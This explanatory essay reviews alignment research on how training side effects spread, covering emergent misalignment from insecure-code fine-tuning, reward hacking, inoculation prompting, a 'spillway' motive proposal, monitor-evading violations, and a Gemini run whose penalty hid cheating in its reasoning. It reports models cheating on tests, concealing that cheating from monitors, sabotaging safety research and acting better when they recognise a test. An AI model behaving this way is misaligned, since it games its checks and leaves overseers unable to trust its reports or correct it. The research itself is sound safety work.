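Kutasov and colleagues tried this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Documents that explained the reasons for good behaviour improved a model's performance on new alignment tests more than demonstrations alone did, and some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. This summary of the result comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues.

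A model can learn from such documents without adopting the goal they describe. A model like the late version of o3 might treat an essay on honesty as information about what earns reward. Later training can also counteract what a model learned from them, as it did for the versions of gpt-oss-20b that learned to cheat on coding tasks despite their character training.

### How narrow training spreads

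Breeders who select for one trait often change others that share its genes. Training language models also has side effects, and some have been much broader than researchers expected.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. Afterwards, the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, giving malicious advice and claiming that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned. But the effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

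Reinforcement learning can produce similar results. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments where the cheats worked. Its behaviour worsened on all six of their measures at about the time it began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of attempts. It also tried to sabotage safety research, though nothing in the training rewarded sabotage. In a comparison run that used the same environments but penalised cheating, none of the six measures worsened.

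One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write as many different characters, and later training makes some of them more likely than others. Bayes' rule shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one character in a thousand is malicious, and that a malicious character gives an unsuspecting user insecure code half the time, while a helpful one does so by mistake 1% of the time. Each example of insecure code then multiplies the odds of a malicious character by 50, so two examples raise its probability from 0.1% to about 71%. Since a malicious character would also behave badly in other ways, training on insecure code could make the model do so too.

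Some evidence for this idea comes from inside language models. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxic characters. When the researchers pushed the activity along these directions, the model behaved worse on a wide range of tasks. On this account, human writing largely determines which behaviours go together, much as shared genes determine which traits go together in Lande's equation.

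A breeder can estimate such links before selecting, and AI researchers are beginning to develop similar tools. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

### Does good behaviour spread too?

If one bad habit can bring others with it, a good one might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by replacing 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning with conversations in which it was rewarded for good behaviour. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks, and used a language model to write difficult situations in twelve fields. In one, a user wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would require new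 firmware. Answers scored higher if they looked for a workaround first, or limited the update to a few robots that were charging.

The comparison model used the same amount of computing power for ordinary reinforcement learning alone. On 53 tests not used in training, the model with the new conversations scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. It did better on 44 of the tests and significantly worse on three.

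In a stricter experiment, the new conversations were only about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One test used programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and scored models on whether they avoided cheating. The score rose a lot, from 0.136 to 0.400 out of a possible 1, but the model still cheated often.

The content of the conversations does not explain these gains. When the researchers kept the multi-field conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. Refusals explain only part of the gain. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% in everyday chat, up from 1.5%. But when the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

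The model might also have learned to behave well when it recognised a test. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 16 tests based on real users' conversations. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but its average gain was only 3.6 points. If the model behaved better on the other tests partly because it recognised them, we would expect a smaller gain here, but real conversations may also have left less room for improvement.

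The training seemed to make good behaviour harder to remove. After further training on bad medical advice, the model's score on a broad misalignment test fell by 0.08, while another model's fell by 0.36. But the other model had not had this stage of reinforcement learning at all, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues also warn that developers could entrench traits they would later want to change.

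This is good evidence that trainers can get helpful behaviour to spread well beyond the situations they trained on, which is more than training on ordinary CoinRun levels achieved. It is weaker evidence that the model has the motive they intended, because a model that had learned that graders generally like honest and careful answers could improve on many of the same tests. Measuring the grader gap before and after this kind of training would help to distinguish the two explanations.

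### Changing the instructions

The security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment suggests another remedy, called *inoculation prompting*. A trainer who expects a flawed reward to encourage cheating tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then removes this instruction after training.

In the earlier example with characters, an instruction to write insecure code makes a helpful character almost as likely to write it as a malicious one. If both would do so 90% of the time, the training example leaves the odds of a malicious character unchanged. The instruction makes the bad behaviour much weaker evidence of a bad character, though it doesn't stop the behaviour.

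Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that models told to misbehave during training were less likely to misbehave once the instruction was removed. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that adding a single line to the prompt reduced the wider misalignment in their models by 75–90%, even though the models still cheated in more than 99% of training attempts.

The method has not fully solved the problem. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues' inoculated models still became somewhat misaligned and cheated after training. In another experiment, inoculated models also cheated after training. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic probably used the method for Claude Opus 4.6, which still cheats on impossible tasks and sometimes on possible ones.

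One likely reason is that the rewards fit more than one goal, as in CoinRun. If every training prompt permits cheating, a model that cheats because it has permission gets the same rewards as one that would cheat anyway. Checking for permission also takes extra computation, so training may favour models that ignore it. A trainer could distinguish the two by including tasks that forbid cheating, but only if the grader can catch cheating on those tasks. A trainer with such a grader for every task would not need to permit cheating.

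### The spillway proposal

Redwood Research proposes a backup plan for when a flawed reward is likely to produce some bad motive. Before reinforcement learning begins, developers would teach the model a fairly harmless motive for cheating, called a *spillway motivation* after the channel that safely carries excess water away from a dam. When the model later cheated, training would strengthen this motive rather than a desire for power.

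They suggest instilling a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developers describe. Once the model is in use, the developers would tell it that it will get the maximum score whatever it does. A model that believed this would no longer have a reason to cheat.

As an invented example, suppose a model values each action at its score, plus half a point if the action helps the user. If cheating scores 10 without helping, and honest work helps but scores 8, honest work is worth only 8.5 and the model cheats. If both are sure to score 10, honest work is worth 10.5 to cheating's 10, so even a weak preference for helping determines what the model does.

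The plan therefore requires a desire to help that survives training. Redwood Research considers this the main uncertainty, because a desire for a high score could by itself produce all the rewarded behaviour and crowd out better motives. The promise also fails if the model does not believe it, or if the model cheats by reflex, for example by always stopping a program early so that its tests appear to pass. A model that learned to work hard only for a score might also stop trying once the score is guaranteed.

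Researchers have tested inoculation prompting several times. The spillway was still untested when Redwood Research proposed it, but Redwood's experiments were under way.

### Penalties and hidden faults

Trainers could instead penalise cheating, as in MacDiarmid and colleagues' comparison run. This works as long as the trainer can detect the cheating. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses what happens when some cheating goes undetected, and tries to explain how a model that seemed to understand its safety instructions could still carry out an unauthorised cyberattack.

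In a hypothetical example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for completing a task. It succeeds 40% of the time if it follows the safety rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them. A monitor catches 20% of violations, and each one caught reduces the reward by 2. Breaking the rules gives an average reward of 0.9 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.5, compared with 0.4 for following them, so training favours breaking them.

Raising the penalty to 3 cuts the reward for this kind of violation to 0.3, but a subtler kind that the monitor catches only 5% of the time would still earn 0.9 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.75. If the agent ever tries the subtler kind, training will strengthen it, and the larger penalty will have helped by eliminating violations that are easier to detect.

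Baum argues that an agent trained this way may come to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. Separate alignment training may not correct this, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart could learn to follow the rules in alignment training and break them in the other. More training could also make the model less safe by improving its ability to evade the monitor. This analysis of incentives identifies what behaviour the reward favours, but not how often real training produces it.

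Google has published a real case in which a penalty hid the behavior it was meant to reduce. Developers read a model's written reasoning to look for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered that reasoning too.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of its cheats that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

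These percentages measure different things, so combining them requires an assumption. If the signs in the solutions are proportional to the number of cheats, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, but a comparison supports the idea that the penalty was responsible. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

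*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That may well be a real improvement, but to be confident, we would want to know that the test could detect cheating the models did not mention, and that developers had not trained the models against that test.

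### Testing as a second round of selection

When developers use a test to decide which models to keep or retrain, they also select for models that pass the test, as Ofria did with his digital organisms.

Suppose a developer has 100 models, of which 10 have a serious flaw, and a test catches nine of the ten. If the developer discards those nine, one flawed model remains among 91, or 1.1%. Now suppose the developer instead retrains the nine until they pass. Each round of retraining removes the flaw 30% of the time, hides it from the test 10% of the time, and otherwise changes nothing. All nine eventually pass, but on average a quarter of them still have the flaw. Including the one the test missed, an average of 3.25 of the 100 models are then flawed, about three times the rate from discarding. The share of retrained models that stay flawed depends only on how often retraining removes a flaw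 compared with how often it hides one, and a developer who looks only at the test cannot measure either.

Eicher (2026) simulated this kind of selection over many generations in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each with a test score, *a*, and a true value, *v*, which is negative if the belief does harm. Models with higher average scores leave more copies in the next generation. A "deceptive" belief is any belief with a positive score and a negative true value, and involves no intention to deceive.

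Eicher first drew scores and values from a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The share of beliefs that start out deceptive is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

This gives 25% when scores and values are unrelated and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Even at 0.8, some deceptive beliefs could become fixed (spread through the whole population), and the number that did varied from run to run. Selection copies whole models, so a harmful belief can spread because the model that holds it also holds many high-scoring beliefs. Without mutation, nothing can replace that belief once its competitors have died out.

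At this correlation, a high score is still good evidence that a belief is not harmful. Under the same formula for the distribution, a belief that scores one standard deviation above average has about a 9% chance of being harmful, and one that scores two above has only a 0.4% chance. The risk is much higher when harmful beliefs form a group that scores as well as the good ones. Eicher simulated this with benign, neutral and deceptive groups, giving the benign and deceptive groups the same average score. When only 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive group, the final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32%. Part of this share probably came from the neutral group, since a neutral belief with a slightly negative value also counts as deceptive.

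Mutation raised the models' scores without improving the models. Under strong selection, the average score was 0.70 without mutation and 0.96 with it. But with mutation, stronger selection slightly lowered the average true value, from −0.058 to −0.083.

Eicher then compared several remedies with an unchanged test. A test that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs reduced true value by 0.060 when used alone. Evaluators that became better at recognising true value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but average scores also fell. Combining both with mutation worked best, reducing the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raising true value by 0.122, with no significant loss in score.

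The result makes sense, because better evaluators change what selection favours, and mutation provides new beliefs to select from. But Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so we can't tell whether all three are necessary. The simulation also improves evaluators simply by raising the correlation between score and value, which real developers would have to find out how to do. Real models do not consist of separate beliefs with fixed values, so the percentages are not forecasts.

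### Automated research on measured failures

In August 2026, researchers in an Anthropic programme let AI agents search for training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and used its score to decide what to try next.

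The scoring was designed to be hard to exploit. The agents had to improve results on three to five benchmarks for each failure, and their score was the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 63%, but the geometric mean would be 43%. If it made no progress on the third, the geometric mean would be zero. The benchmarks also covered different versions of the same failure. For example, the ones for jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model answer harmful requests, used three kinds of attack, so a model that had learned to recognise only one kind would have scored badly.

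The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost all of the open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. This supports the idea that varied situations help separate a goal from its proxies.

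The agents' methods also outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which people had submitted any. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's performance. If 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner would appear about 13 points better than it was. The results from the new benchmark and the open-ended conversations are therefore more convincing than the winning score.

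These results show that improvement can extend beyond the tests used to produce it, but they do not show how far, because the new benchmark and the conversations still tested for the failure that the agents had set out to reduce. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures partly because good benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast this work with harder problems, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check the answer. On such problems, the score would have to come from judges who make mistakes, and any of the 150 attempts to raise the score could find those mistakes.
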